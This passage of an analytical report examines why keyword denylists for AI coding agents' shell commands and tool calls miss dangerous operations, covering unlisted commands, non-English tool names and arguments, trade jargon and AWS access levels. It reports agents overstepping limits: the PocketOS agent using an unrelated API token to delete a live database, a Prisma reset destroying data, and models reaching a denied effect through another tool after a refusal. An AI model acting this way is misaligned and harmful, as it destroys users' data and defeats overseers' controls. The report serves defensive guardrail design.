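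Rule writers can reduce false blocks by distinguishing between uses of the same command. Claude Code runs read-only forms of `git` without a prompt, while other forms need approval or a matching rule. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a dictionary in OpenCode, with about 130 entries, that records how many words are needed to identify what a command does. A user who permanently approves `git commit` therefore doesn't approve every other `git` command. Someone has to write these distinctions for each command, and OpenCode's developers used an LLM to do it.

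Vendors can also handle some synonyms once for all their users. In Microsoft's PowerShell, one command can have several short aliases. Claude Code converts the common ones to the full name before matching, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists files, also matches `gci`, `ls` and `dir`. This works because the aliases are exact synonyms, but most of the alternatives that ShellSieve found are separate programs with overlapping uses, so this conversion can't cover them.

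*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) compares the default rules for shell commands in six coding agents. Cursor had none, OpenCode 10, Gemini CLI 75, Codex 120, VS Code Copilot 122 and Claude Code about 150. The rules in Codex and Copilot take up roughly 4,700 and 5,600 lines of code. Default rules can allow commands as well as block them, so even the longest set contains fewer denials than blocking file reads alone would require. A complete list would also go out of date whenever someone installed a new program that can read files.

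### Why authors miss commands

Chen and Lin tested three possible causes. One is that authors don't know the missing commands exist. Chen and Lin measured how well known a command is by its rank in Debian's Popularity Contest, which collects data on software volunteers have installed. Less popular commands were more likely to be missed, especially for reading, writing and creating files. For deletion, popularity made essentially no difference.

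The researchers treat this as support for the explanation, and for most operations it probably is. They report only their smallest p-value, 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, so it's unclear how strong the evidence is for the other operations. The pattern may also arise because people writing a keyword list leave out obscure commands they know but that no agent is likely to use, which is sensible if the list is meant to prevent accidents.

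List authors may also leave out multi-purpose commands deliberately, to keep their harmless uses available. The median command that performs several of the seven operations was a missed alternative for 664 lists, compared with 281 for the median single-operation command. If you pick one command of each kind at random, the multi-purpose one has the higher count about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), but it is small by the convention the researchers use.

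This supports the idea that multi-purpose commands cause gaps, but it is little evidence of whether authors omit them on purpose. The researchers added up each command's misses over all seven operations, so a command that performs three operations has three chances to be missed and would tend to have a higher count even if authors picked their entries at random. The comparison also includes only 144 commands, fewer than the average list would need for reading alone, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

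The researchers rejected a third explanation, that authors miss commands whose ability to perform an operation is hidden. They checked tldr-pages, a collection of short, volunteer-written manuals that show each command's most common uses. Among commands whose short manual stated the operation, 40.1% were missed alternatives, compared with 5.7% of the others. For reading, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. The researchers conclude that most of the missed commands are openly documented.

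The percentages don't establish that conclusion. A command whose manual mentions reading files is more likely to be able to read them, and only a command that can read files can be a missed alternative for reading. A better test would compare, among commands that can perform an operation, how often authors omit those whose manuals mention it and those whose manuals don't.

Whether "most" is right also depends on the sizes of the two groups, which the paper doesn't give. If 100 manuals stated an operation and 1,000 didn't, the same percentages would mean 40 documented alternatives and 57 undocumented ones. Still, 40.1% is high enough that an author who searched the short manuals would find many commands to add.

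### How much a partial list helps against accidents

Defenders of denylists reply that the lists guard against accidents. Anthropic says a deny rule for a shell command covers the form Claude usually writes. If that is right, a short list could prevent many accidents even if it leaves hundreds of alternative commands unblocked.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 72 incidents from real use. Of these, 62 were accidents with no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. Attacks may be underrepresented, because people are more likely to notice a missing database than a copied password.

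Filters also fail in practice. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and traced 52 of them partly to filters that checked a command's text rather than its effect. Prompt injection played a part in 21. But the 52 include harmful commands that an allowlist let through, and some of the reports describe demonstrations or weaknesses that harmed nobody. The reports also can't show how many accidents filters prevented, because people rarely report a command that a filter stopped.

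Similarly, Chen and Lin show that most lists have gaps that could let an accident through, but not how often agents use each command that can perform a given operation, such as deletion.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 200 commands perform an operation and agents use them in proportion to 1/rank, so that they use the second most common command half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A list of the k most common commands then covers this share of uses:

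(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200)

| Commands listed | Share of names covered | Share of uses covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 50% |
| 50 | 25% | 77% |
| 100 | 50% | 88% |
| 150 | 75% | 95% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

In this illustration, the first 10 entries cover half of all uses and the last 50 add only five percentage points. An author who worries only about accidents could reasonably stop adding entries well before the end of the list.

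Real agents may rely on even fewer commands. In the runs by the shell-only agent, ten commands made up 98% of the uses that the researchers classed as observation, and listing directories with `ls` and reading files with `cat` made up 65%. By contrast, *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports more than 720 different Linux commands in 11,255 runs, although its tasks were meant to produce variety. Neither count separates commands by operation, so neither provides real figures for deletion to replace the 1/rank assumption.

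Protection against deletion is probably weaker than the illustration suggests. A deletion command's popularity did not affect whether authors missed it, so the gaps may include fairly common commands. An agent can also delete files by running a script whose name is not on any list.

A partial list prevents even less when agents retry after a refusal. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave nine models ordinary tasks in which the host program denied one tool call but had no rule against another tool with the same effect. With no attacker and no hint, seven of the models achieved the denied effect anyway in 3% to 30% of runs. If a list catches half of all harmful actions and the agent finds another way after 30% of refusals, the list prevents only 35% of those actions.

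One sentence of advice on how to continue, placed next to the denial, raised the range for those seven models to 46–100%. Developers who suggest an alternative in a refusal therefore need to make sure it doesn't lead to the same result.

Chen and Lin assume that unlisted commands go to a person or an LLM judge for approval. But according to *Harness Engineering*, OpenCode allows commands inside the project folder by default and ships no denylist of its own. A command missing from the user's denylist therefore runs there without review, unless the user has changed that default. OpenCode lists make up a third of the sample.

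## Tool names and arguments in languages other than English

Linux commands such as `cat` have the same names in every country, but the tools that a company builds for its own agents may have names in the local language. The values that agents pass to these tools also vary by language. A single tool call can mix languages because its parts come from different people at different times.

| Text in the call | Who chooses it | When | Likely language |
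|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The developer | Before any call | Usually English, sometimes the developer's own |
| Argument name | The developer | Before any call | The same as the tool name |
| Value from a fixed set, such as `open` or `closed` | The developer sets the options and the model picks one | Options before any call, choice in each call | Usually the same as the tool name |
| Free-text value | The model, often copying from the user or a document | In each call | Hard to predict |

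Suppose a user asks an agent in Hindi to delete the file on a customer called Sharma. The model might call `delete_record` with the value `शर्मा की फ़ाइल` ("Sharma's file"). A filter that blocks tool names containing `delete` stops this call, whatever language the user writes in. But if the only available tool is a general one, `update_record`, with a free-text `action` argument, the model may set `action` to `हटाएँ` ("remove"). A filter that searches argument values for `delete` misses this call.

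When a guardrail misses a Hindi word, harm can result only if the tool's software can act on that word. Software that accepts only the English word `delete` returns an error and leaves the file in place. The risk is greater for tools that pass free text to another model, or that work on files and tables with Hindi names.

### How common non-English identifiers are

*Is This Code Written in English?* (Pawelka and Jürgens, 2015) examines the comments and identifiers in 23 software projects. The open-source projects contained almost no text in other languages, but the industry projects used noticeably more German, in identifiers as well as comments. Pawelka and Jürgens point out that code in an unfamiliar language looks almost undocumented to a developer. An English word list similarly fails to match terms in other languages.

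*Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) is a much larger study of public code on GitHub from 2015 to May 2025. It measured how many files contained non-English text across 48,125 code changes in five programming languages.

| Part of the code | Files with non-English text, 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| String literals (text inside the program) | 3.2% | 9.6% |
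| Identifiers | 0.14% | 0.28% |

Function names, the closest equivalent of tool names, stayed almost entirely English. The share of files with non-English string literals, which are closer to argument values, tripled. On this evidence, an English-only filter should work much better on tool names than on argument values. The doubling for identifiers may mean little, because the researchers sampled 385 changes a month and 0.28% of that is about one change.

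The study probably undercounts names like `eliminar_cliente`. It discarded any text whose language the detection software couldn't identify with at least 90% confidence, a threshold that is hard to reach with a name of one or two words. The researchers also focused part of their analysis on non-Latin scripts. The ten languages they list for developers' discussions include Chinese, Korean and Russian but not Spanish, Portuguese or German. They attribute the lack of non-English identifiers partly to older tools' poor support for other scripts and the trouble of switching keyboards. Neither reason applies to a Spanish name written in unaccented Latin letters.

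Public code is also a poor guide to private code. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies' closed code often contains languages other than English, though its evidence for this is the 2015 study. Business agents mostly call internal tools, which are private code, and there seem to be no recent figures on the languages used in them.

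Agents can also call other organisations' services through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another's functions. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, collected 3,571 working APIs from 40 countries. They started with 49,937 APIs, 24% of them from a single Chinese marketplace. The finished dataset has 17,540 tasks in 29 languages, with 69.5% in English and 20% in Chinese.

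Those percentages describe the tasks, and the paper doesn't count the languages of the API names. They also don't measure what users ask for, because an LLM wrote the requests. Its instructions were to use the language of the API's country, or English for services with worldwide coverage, which make up 64.2% of the APIs. The dataset does show that an agent can easily connect to tools from developers in dozens of countries.

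No published study appears to have tested a keyword filter on non-English tool names, so the miss rate is unknown. It probably varies widely between workplaces, depending on which language their developers use for names. A team can check the names of its own tools to see how many its filter would miss.

### Which language the model writes values in

In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) tested how changing only the user's language affects tool calls. They started from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used English test of picking a tool and filling in its arguments. GPT-5 translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and speakers of those languages checked the translations. The tool names, argument names and descriptions stayed in English, and a call counted as correct only if every value matched the expected English text.

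Across the 13 models, the most common new problem was an argument value written in the user's language. The models had usually chosen the right tool and interpreted the request correctly, but then copied a Chinese or Hindi phrase into the call. This happened most in Chinese, less in Hindi and rarely in Igbo, a Nigerian language with little text available for training models. In Igbo, the models more often misinterpreted the request.

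An English keyword filter on argument values would therefore probably miss more calls from Chinese speakers than from Igbo speakers. If missing data were the only problem, one might expect the opposite. Igbo speakers face a different risk, that the model will misunderstand them and call the wrong tool or act on the wrong record.

Luo and colleagues also translated requests but left the words needed for the arguments in English, and far fewer argument values were then in the wrong language. People often mix languages this way, for example by using an English product name in a Hindi sentence, so two Hindi requests for the same action can produce values in different languages.

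Models can also make the opposite error, translating a value into English when it should stay in the user's language. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), Chauhan, Butler and colleagues at Amazon treat a value as correct if it is in the user's language, unless the tool requires something else. They translated the Berkeley test, including the expected values, into Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. In one example, a user asks in Spanish to add "pan sin gluten" to an order, and the model calls the right tool with the value "gluten-free bread", which might not match the product in a shop's Spanish catalogue.

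Without fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B scored 52.3% and 45.9% for language consistency on two Spanish test sets. On the second set, it scored 42.5% in French, 39.2% in Italian and 55.2% in Dutch. Fine-tuning on Spanish examples raised the score on the first Spanish set to as much as 79.1%, but many values were still in the wrong language.

These scores don't show how common the error is in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the 832 turns of conversation (16% of the dataset) where a value had a translation or an untuned model had already made the error. The second criterion makes the scores worse than they would be on a random sample.

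The two studies count opposite things as errors, so their findings are compatible. Luo and colleagues penalise a Chinese value when the tool expects English, while Chauhan and colleagues penalise an English value when the tool expects Spanish. A model that switched unpredictably between the user's language and English would do badly on both tests.

The language of a request doesn't reliably predict the language of the argument values. If a Spanish speaker's requests led to Spanish values half the time and English values the other half, even a complete keyword list in just one of those languages would miss half of the dangerous values. The list needs both languages, and it may need others because an agent can copy a value from a document or folder name. For example, an English request to clear out an old folder can produce a Japanese value if the folder has a Japanese name.

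One possible solution is to make every value English before the filter checks it. Luo and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, and none brought performance back to its English level. Telling models to write English values reduced the problem, but they followed the instruction inconsistently. Translating the whole request first usually worked better than translating the values afterwards, because the full request gives the translator more context.

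Translation can replace the expected word with a synonym, so a filter that checks translated values could miss a deletion because the translator chose "erase" or "clear". The filter would need an English keyword list that includes such synonyms, as well as a good translator. Developers can avoid much of this problem by restricting an argument to a fixed set of options, because the program can then reject any other value, whatever its language.

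### Tools described in another language

Developers can also translate the tool definitions that the model reads. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEATauBench* for simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. They translated one part of the system at a time into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino.

| What was in the other language | Average success rate |
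|---|---|
| Nothing (all English) | 0.62 |
| Conversation only | 0.61 |
| Tool descriptions and options only | 0.55 |
| Conversation, tools, policies and database text | 0.51 |

The third row averages two models and the others average three, so the drop from 0.61 to 0.55 may partly reflect the choice of models. The overall fall is clearer. It was largest in Thai, where success in the fully translated setting was 0.45.

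Tool names stayed the same throughout, so an English filter on names would have worked as before. The options for argument values changed, so the agent chose a Thai or Vietnamese option, which software converted to the original English value before the tool ran. A filter on these values would need only English if it ran after the conversion, but all five languages if it ran before.

Such a layer depends on consistent translation. Two options with the same translation can't be told apart, so Nguyen and colleagues checked the 430 translated options in both directions and found no collisions. But 2,849 of the 14,890 translated items in customers' orders (19%) had a different name from the same product in the translated catalogue. The researchers later corrected these names, although the success rates come from the uncorrected version. A rule that protects a record by its translated name could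 likewise match one translation and miss the other.

A mistranslation can also change what an action does. Native speakers who reviewed the Indonesian text found a case where a gift card was confused with a credit card. Such an error could make a filter on payment methods apply the wrong rule, even if its word list were complete.

An Arabic benchmark gives developers a practical reason to keep tool definitions in English. In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, varying the languages of the request and the tool definitions separately. When only the language of the definitions differed, accuracy was higher with English in 322 comparisons and with Arabic in 37. When only the language of the request differed, accuracy was higher with English in 350 comparisons and with Arabic in 10, and Arabic requests reduced accuracy by an average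 of 5–10%.

Poor translation may explain some of this gap, since software did most of the translating with little human review. The study's relevance to tool names is also unclear, because one passage lists function names among the translated parts while another lists only descriptions and argument names.

A team that tests its agent with tool definitions in both English and Arabic will often find that the English ones work better, even for Arabic-speaking users. This makes an English filter on tool names more useful for newly written tools. The benefit doesn't extend to older software, because a connector that turns a company's existing database procedures into tools will usually keep the procedures' names.

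A model can call the wrong tool even when the tool names are in English. *MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on requests in 52 languages. The best model made the correct call for 57.4% of English requests and 6.8% of Amharic ones. Newer models presumably do better, but where a gap remains, speakers of less common languages will see more wrong calls. Some of those could be destructive calls that nobody asked for, and a filter that checks tool names for English keywords can catch them.

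### Extending a list for "delete"

Suppose an agent starts office routines through a tool called `run_workflow`, which takes the routine's name as its argument. Offices in Spain, Germany and Japan have named their own routines. The company wants to block routines that delete data, and it tries three lists. A list matches if any of its entries appears anywhere in the normalised name.

- **List A** has one verb per language in its dictionary form: `eliminar`, `löschen`, `削除`.
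- **List B** adds other common verbs: `borrar`, `entfernen`, `消去`, `消す`.
- **List C** uses shorter stems to catch more forms: `elimin`, `borra`, `lösch`, `entfern`, `削除`, `消`.

| Routine | Meaning | Deletes data? | Lists that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eliminar_cliente` | Delete customer | Yes | A, B, C |
| `borrar_factura` | Delete invoice | Yes | B, C |
| `borrado_pedidos` | Deletion of orders | Yes | C |
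| `kunde_löschen` | Delete customer | Yes | A, B, C |
| `rechnung_entfernen` | Remove invoice | Yes | B, C |
| `datenlöschung` | Data deletion | Yes | C |
| `顧客削除` | Delete customer | Yes | A, B, C |
| `請求書消去` | Erase invoice | Yes | B, C |
| `登録抹消` | Erase registration | Yes | C |
| `guardar_borrador` | Save draft | No | C |
| `entfernung_berechnen` | Calculate distance | No | C |
| `feuerlöscher_prüfen` | Inspect fire extinguishers | No | C |
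| `消費税計算` | Calculate sales tax | No | C |
| `照明を消す` | Turn off the lights | No | B, C |

List A covers three of the nine destructive routines (33%) and blocks nothing harmless. List B covers six (67%) with one false block. List C covers all nine but also blocks all five harmless routines. Those five are in the table because their names collide with the stems, so a real office would have a lower rate of false blocks. But offices routinely handle drafts, distances and sales tax, so users would soon complain about the blocks.

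The obvious remedy is a list of exceptions, but this can create new misses. If `borrador` ("draft") exempts the whole name, the filter allows `eliminar_borrador` ("delete draft"). The filter should ignore only the excepted word and check the rest of the name. That doesn't help with `Entfernung`, which means both "distance" and "removal" in German, because an exception for it would allow a routine that removes records.

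Languages also differ in how many forms each verb has. The Spanish `eliminar` has forms such as `elimina`, `elimine` and `eliminado`, plus the noun `eliminación`. The German participle `gelöscht` starts with a prefix, so a rule that checks only the start of a word misses it. The Japanese `削除` keeps the same two characters because the endings attach to a separate verb, while `消す` changes to `消した` or `消して`. Katzy and colleagues note that Chinese has no such inflection and that Polish has a great deal. They also mention that people often write Greek in Latin letters and leave the accents off Polish, which adds more spellings.

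Word order can cause a rule to miss a tool name even when the verb is on the list. English names usually put the verb first, so `delete_*` is a natural pattern. Translating it as `eliminar_*` works for the Spanish customer routine above. But `löschen_*` doesn't match `kunde_löschen`, because the German name ends with the verb. The Japanese name `顧客削除` also ends with the verb.

Each new language can also cause false blocks in the languages already on the list. The Norwegian command for "delete" is `slett`, which appears in the middle of "newsletter". A company that added Norwegian to such a list would stop its agent from running `send_newsletter`.

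A denylist that covers three verbs in each of ten languages, with five forms of each verb, would need 150 entries for deletion alone, far more than the typical denylist in Chen and Lin's sample. A team can keep the work manageable by limiting its rules on names to the languages its developers use, and by asking a speaker of each language to check the entries and the harmless words that contain them. Rules on argument values need to cover more languages, including those of users and documents.

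### Identifiers that stay the same in every language

Some systems avoid the need for translation by giving each object a fixed identifier as well as a displayed name. Windows has a built-in group called Administrators, whose members can control the whole computer. The group is called `Administratoren` in German, `Administradores` in Spanish and `Järjestelmänvalvojat` in Finnish. A rule that looks for `Administrators` misses all three, and no stem of the English word would match the Finnish name.

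Windows identifies the group by a security identifier (SID), `S-1-5-32-544`, which is the same on every Windows computer in every language. The number 32 marks the built-in groups and 544 is the number for Administrators. Renaming the group doesn't change its SID.

To stop an agent from adding users to this group, a filter can take the group name from the call, look up its SID in Windows and compare that with the blocked one. One rule then covers every translation. The lookup has to use the same computer or company directory that will carry out the command, because another system may not have that name or may use it for a different group.

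Only built-in groups have SIDs that are the same everywhere. Groups that a company creates get their own SIDs, which the rule's author has to look up. Because a SID identifies the group but not the action, the filter still has to distinguish adding a member from listing the members.

A company can give each of its own tools a fixed identifier when it connects the tool to an agent. `delete_customer`, `eliminar_cliente` and `顧客削除` could all point to the same entry in a register, and a single rule on that entry would cover all three. Someone who understands each tool has to assign it to an entry, because the identifier only records what that person knows about the tool's effect.

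## Domain jargon and names that do not state their effect

A tool's name may not show its effect, so someone who registers tools by effect first has to find out what each one does. Accountants "void" invoices and engineers "drain" servers, but few people would think to list either verb as dangerous. Some business software labels its functions with codes that contain no words. The effect of a general-purpose tool such as `run_query` depends on its argument.

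### Trade words for irreversible acts

Accountants rarely delete records, because auditors need to see what changed. Instead, they void an invoice to cancel it, reverse a payment by posting an opposite entry, and write off a debt that they don't expect to collect. Any of these actions can cost the company money if applied to the wrong record. A filter that blocks `delete`, `remove` and `drop` allows `void_invoice`, even though voiding an invoice is irreversible in Stripe, a payment service.

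Cloud engineers have their own terms for removing things. In Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, draining a machine removes its programs before maintenance. The command normally stops if a program keeps temporary data there, but the caller can add an option that discards the data. AWS's encryption service uses "retire" for deleting a grant, which is a permission to use a key.

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Redshift*, in its edition for AWS's China regions, lists 140 operations for Redshift, a data warehouse. By AWS's labels, 94 of them change data, settings, tags or permissions. The three-word list of `delete`, `remove` and `drop` matches 21 of those 94 names (22%), all through `delete`.

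Many of the other 73 are harmless, such as making a backup. But `AuthorizeSnapshotAccess` lets another AWS account restore a copy of the data, `PurchaseReservedNodeOffering` commits the company to paying for computing capacity, and `DisableLogging` turns off the audit log. A team could reasonably ignore all three if it cares only about deletion, but not if it is worried about leaks or spending.

Migration tools, which change a database's structure in recorded steps, use the mild word "reset" for a destructive operation. In Prisma, a widely used one, `migrate reset` erases the data and rebuilds the tables. Developers routinely do this on test copies, but an agent may confuse a test copy with the live database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 made this mistake in a July 2026 case and destroyed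 a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. The Russian news site files the story under Prisma and migration.

### Codes and abbreviations

SAP's business software identifies many functions by short transaction codes. `FB03` displays an accounting document and `FB08` reverses one. The codes differ by one digit, and a dictionary or synonym list would not help a filter tell them apart. Companies can also add their own codes, which usually start with Y or Z and which outsiders cannot look up.

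Once somebody has looked up a code, though, it is easier to block than a word. SAP's codes are the same in every display language, so a single entry for `FB08` works in every office.

The filter should compare the whole code. If it searches for `fb08` anywhere in the text and ignores capitals, it will sometimes match part of the long random identifiers that software gives to records. In the most common format, with 32 hexadecimal digits, this happens in about one identifier in 4,400. An agent that handles 10,000 of them a day would be wrongly blocked about twice a day.

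Abbreviations are less reliable because they can have several meanings. In hospitals, "DC" can mean discharging a patient or discontinuing a drug, so even a doctor might not know what a tool called `dc_request` does without reading its documentation.

### Tools whose effect is in the argument

AWS offers a server that lets agents use its cloud. One of the server's tools, `call_aws`, runs commands from AWS's command-line program, so an agent can use the same tool name to list some files or delete a company's storage. A newer set of AWS tools also includes one that runs scripts.

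Redshift has a similar operation for database queries, `ExecuteStatement`. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Redshift Data API*, it "grants permission to execute a query", whatever the query does. A third example is `curl`, a standard program that sends web requests. It can fetch a weather forecast or close an account, depending on the address and data in the request.

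The arguments of these tools have the same naming problems as the tool names. The command `aws s3 sync` sounds like a harmless copy, but AWS cautions that it can overwrite entire directories without warning. Newer versions of the server restrict file operations to one working folder by default. A database query can also run a stored procedure, which is a program saved in the database. The filter can then check only the procedure's name, perhaps `month_end`, which does not describe what the procedure does.

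### Ordinary work that sounds dangerous

A team could add `void`, `reverse`, `write_off` and `reset` to its list, but these words also appear in harmless names. The same is true of `kill`, `execute`, `terminate` and `drop`, which are routine computing terms even though they sound alarming elsewhere. The made-up examples below show two ways a list can block harmless names.

| Listed word | Harmless name | Meaning | Does whole-word matching allow it? |
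|---|---|---|---|
| `kill` | `list_skills` | Show an agent's skills | Yes |
| `void` | `avoid_tolls` | Plan a route without toll roads | Yes |
| `write_off` | `write_offset` | Save a position in a file | Yes |
| `reset` | `list_presets` | Show saved settings | Yes |
| `kill` | `kill_frozen_tab` | Close a browser tab | No |
| `drop` | `eye_drop_dose` | Look up a dose of eye drops | No |
| `reverse` | `reverse_geocode` | Turn map coordinates into an address | No |
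| `terminate` | `terminate_call` | Hang up the phone | No |
| `execute` | `execute_search` | Run a search | No |

Whole-word matching fixes the first four, as it did for `open_dropdown`. In the other five, the keyword appears as a whole word but describes something harmless. Every trade word the team adds makes such false matches more common.

The share of operation names that contain a blocked word can be a poor guide to how much work the block stops. The Redshift query interface has 11 operations, and `execute` appears in the names of two of them, or 18%. But those two run all the queries, so an agent behind a filter that blocks `execute` couldn't read any rows through this interface. A hospital and a software company would probably get very different false-block rates from the same word list, so a team would need to measure its own rate by running the filter over a log of ordinary calls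 and having someone who knows the tools check what it blocked.

One remedy is to block each word only in the system where it is dangerous. AWS's server for agents blocks `get` and `put` only in AWS's service for processing large datasets, where they start other programs on the user's computer. Blocking `get` everywhere would stop much of an agent's harmless reading.

### How AWS labels actions by effect

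AWS gives every action one of five access levels to describe what the action lets the caller do (*Access levels in policy summaries*).

| Access level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | See which resources exist, but not their contents | `ListBucket` |
| Read | See contents and attributes without editing them | `GetObject` |
| Tagging | Change only the labels attached to a resource | `TagRole` |
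| Write | Create, delete or modify resources | `DeleteBucket` |
| Permissions management | Change who has access | `PutBucketPolicy` |

The verb in an operation's name usually matches its access level. In the Redshift table, a rule that allows every name starting with `Describe`, `Get` or `List` would pass 48 operations, and 46 of them only read or list. This is much better than the result of the three-word denylist, partly because AWS names its operations consistently. A company with tools from 20 suppliers can't assume their names will be consistent.

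The two exceptions, `GetClusterCredentials` and a variant of it, supply temporary logins to the database, and AWS labels both Write. `GetClusterCredentials` can also create a database user and add the user to a group.

Verbs can be misleading in other ways too. AWS labels `GenerateCredentialReport` as Read, although the name suggests that it creates something. `ListDatabases` is also Read, while `ListTables` is List. *IAM Policies*, in the guide to Policy Sentry, a tool for writing AWS permissions, shows that in the encryption service `CreateCustomKeyStore` is Write but `CreateGrant` is Permissions management, because a grant lets someone else use a key. In Redshift, a call to `AddPartner` or `CreateTags` also uses the permission for the matching delete action.

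AWS labels its own agent tools in the same way. The permission `InvokeMcp`, whose name does not indicate its effect, has the access level List, while permission to call "privileged tools" on another AWS server for agents has the level Write.

A filter that uses these levels avoids most problems with vocabulary, but the levels are coarse. Write covers both `CreateBucket` and `DeleteBucket`, so the filter can't distinguish creating a storage area from deleting one. Write also covers `ExecuteStatement`, even when the query only reads data. A rule that lists the levels to allow is safer than one that blocks only Write, which would let through `DeleteBucketPolicy` because AWS's guide puts that action under Permissions management.

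People also assign the levels, and they make mistakes. Salesforce, which develops Policy Sentry, added a way to override AWS's levels because some were wrong. Such labels are much scarcer outside AWS. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 MCP tools, of which 12.9% had an annotation indicating whether a tool able to change things was destructive.

### Names that disagree with the code

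Software researchers have studied misleading names for years, mainly because such names confuse programmers. *An Ensemble Approach for Annotating Source Code Identifiers with Part-of-speech Tags* (2021) summarises work by Høst and Østvold, who analysed a large body of Java code to learn what each verb usually means in the name of a method (a named block of code). They could then flag any method that behaved unlike others with the same verb.

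*IDEAL* (2021) presents a program that checks names against fixed rules. It flags a method whose name starts with "get" if the method returns nothing or does more than fetch a stored value. It also flags an "is" method that returns something other than true or false. These rules are based on the form of the code, so they can identify odd names but not dangerous methods. A `get` method that deletes a file and returns the expected value could pass.

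Many mismatches between a method's name and its effect are harmless. *Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) gives the example of `play_separated_track`, which returns data and doesn't play anything. A keyword filter would treat this read as an action.

A tool's description can be wrong too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) classifies the ways a tool's code can differ from its description. In one illustration, a tool described as searching local files by name also gives every user of the computer access to the search folder. Neither a word list nor a careful human reader could detect this from the description.

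Text can also mislead professionals who classify tools. One security vendor's catalogue of MCP tools lists `suggest_aws_commands` among the tools that permanently delete resources and `call_aws` among the read-only ones. According to AWS's documentation, `suggest_aws_commands` proposes commands and `call_aws` runs them. On its page for a different server, the same vendor rates a tool called `call_aws` as high risk.

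### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with its login details. It found an API token, a digital key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at the cloud provider Railway. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours.

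Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that the call had also deleted the backups. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that the company keeps further copies off-site. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

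Abdelwahab also prints the command, which used `curl` to send Railway a POST request, a general type of web request. The request body contained the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Whether a filter for "delete" would have caught the command depends on which text it searched and how it matched words.

| Rule | Text it would have compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name contains `delete` | The name of the agent's shell tool | Miss |
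| Command starts with `rm`, the usual Linux command for deleting files | `curl` | Miss |
| Web request is of the type DELETE | `POST` | Miss |
| `delete` anywhere, in lower case only | `volumeDelete` | Miss |
| `delete` as a whole word, without splitting names | `volumeDelete` | Miss |
| `delete` anywhere, ignoring capitals | `volumeDelete` | Block |
| `delete` as a whole word, after splitting names and ignoring capitals | `volume`, `delete` | Block |

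The most obvious word on any denylist would have caught the PocketOS command if the filter had read the whole command and handled capitals correctly. The case is therefore weak evidence that lists need more words, and better evidence against rules that check only a tool's name or the start of a command.

A specialist might have listed `mutation` instead. Railway's API uses the query language GraphQL, which calls any request that changes data a mutation, so the keyword would have caught the deletion whatever the operation was named. In a genetics laboratory, the same keyword would cause frequent false blocks.

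Catching the word would have helped only if the reviewer then refused the call. The command named its target only by an identifier, without the words "production" or "database". In an explanation quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version. Such explanations are poor evidence of why a model acted, but a person reading the same text could easily have made the same guess. The token also gave access to everything in the account. A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the call regardless of its wording.

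The name also didn't show whether the deletion could be undone. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about data lost earlier that month, a Railway employee said that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the website, but that `volumeDelete` took effect immediately. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Because an operation's effect can change without a change of name, even a correct entry in a register of tools can go out of date.

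### What accident collections record

Researchers can't estimate how many accidents a word list would have prevented without knowing the command that caused each one. Public collections seldom have a field for it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has fields for the industry, the type of harm, who was affected and the AI system's task, but none for the command.

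The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the API as a system implicated in the incident. The database also reprints the PC Gamer article, where `volumeDelete` appears in a quotation from Crane. Researchers could search such reprints for commands, but they would find only those a journalist chose to quote, and unusual or dramatic commands are probably overrepresented.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That could be enough for a rough estimate of coverage for accidents if researchers could obtain the original commands. They can obtain the PocketOS command because Crane posted about the loss and Railway published the command in its reply. Companies that keep the exact text of every tool call could estimate coverage for their own accidents without making them public.

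## What word lists in content moderation show about language gaps

Social media companies were filtering words in many languages long before developers connected language models to company databases, so they have the longest record of how word lists fail across languages. The best-documented cases concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds, reviews some of the company's decisions and publishes its reasons, including explanations of how Meta came to add particular words to its lists or leave them off.

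### The rule on "shaheed"

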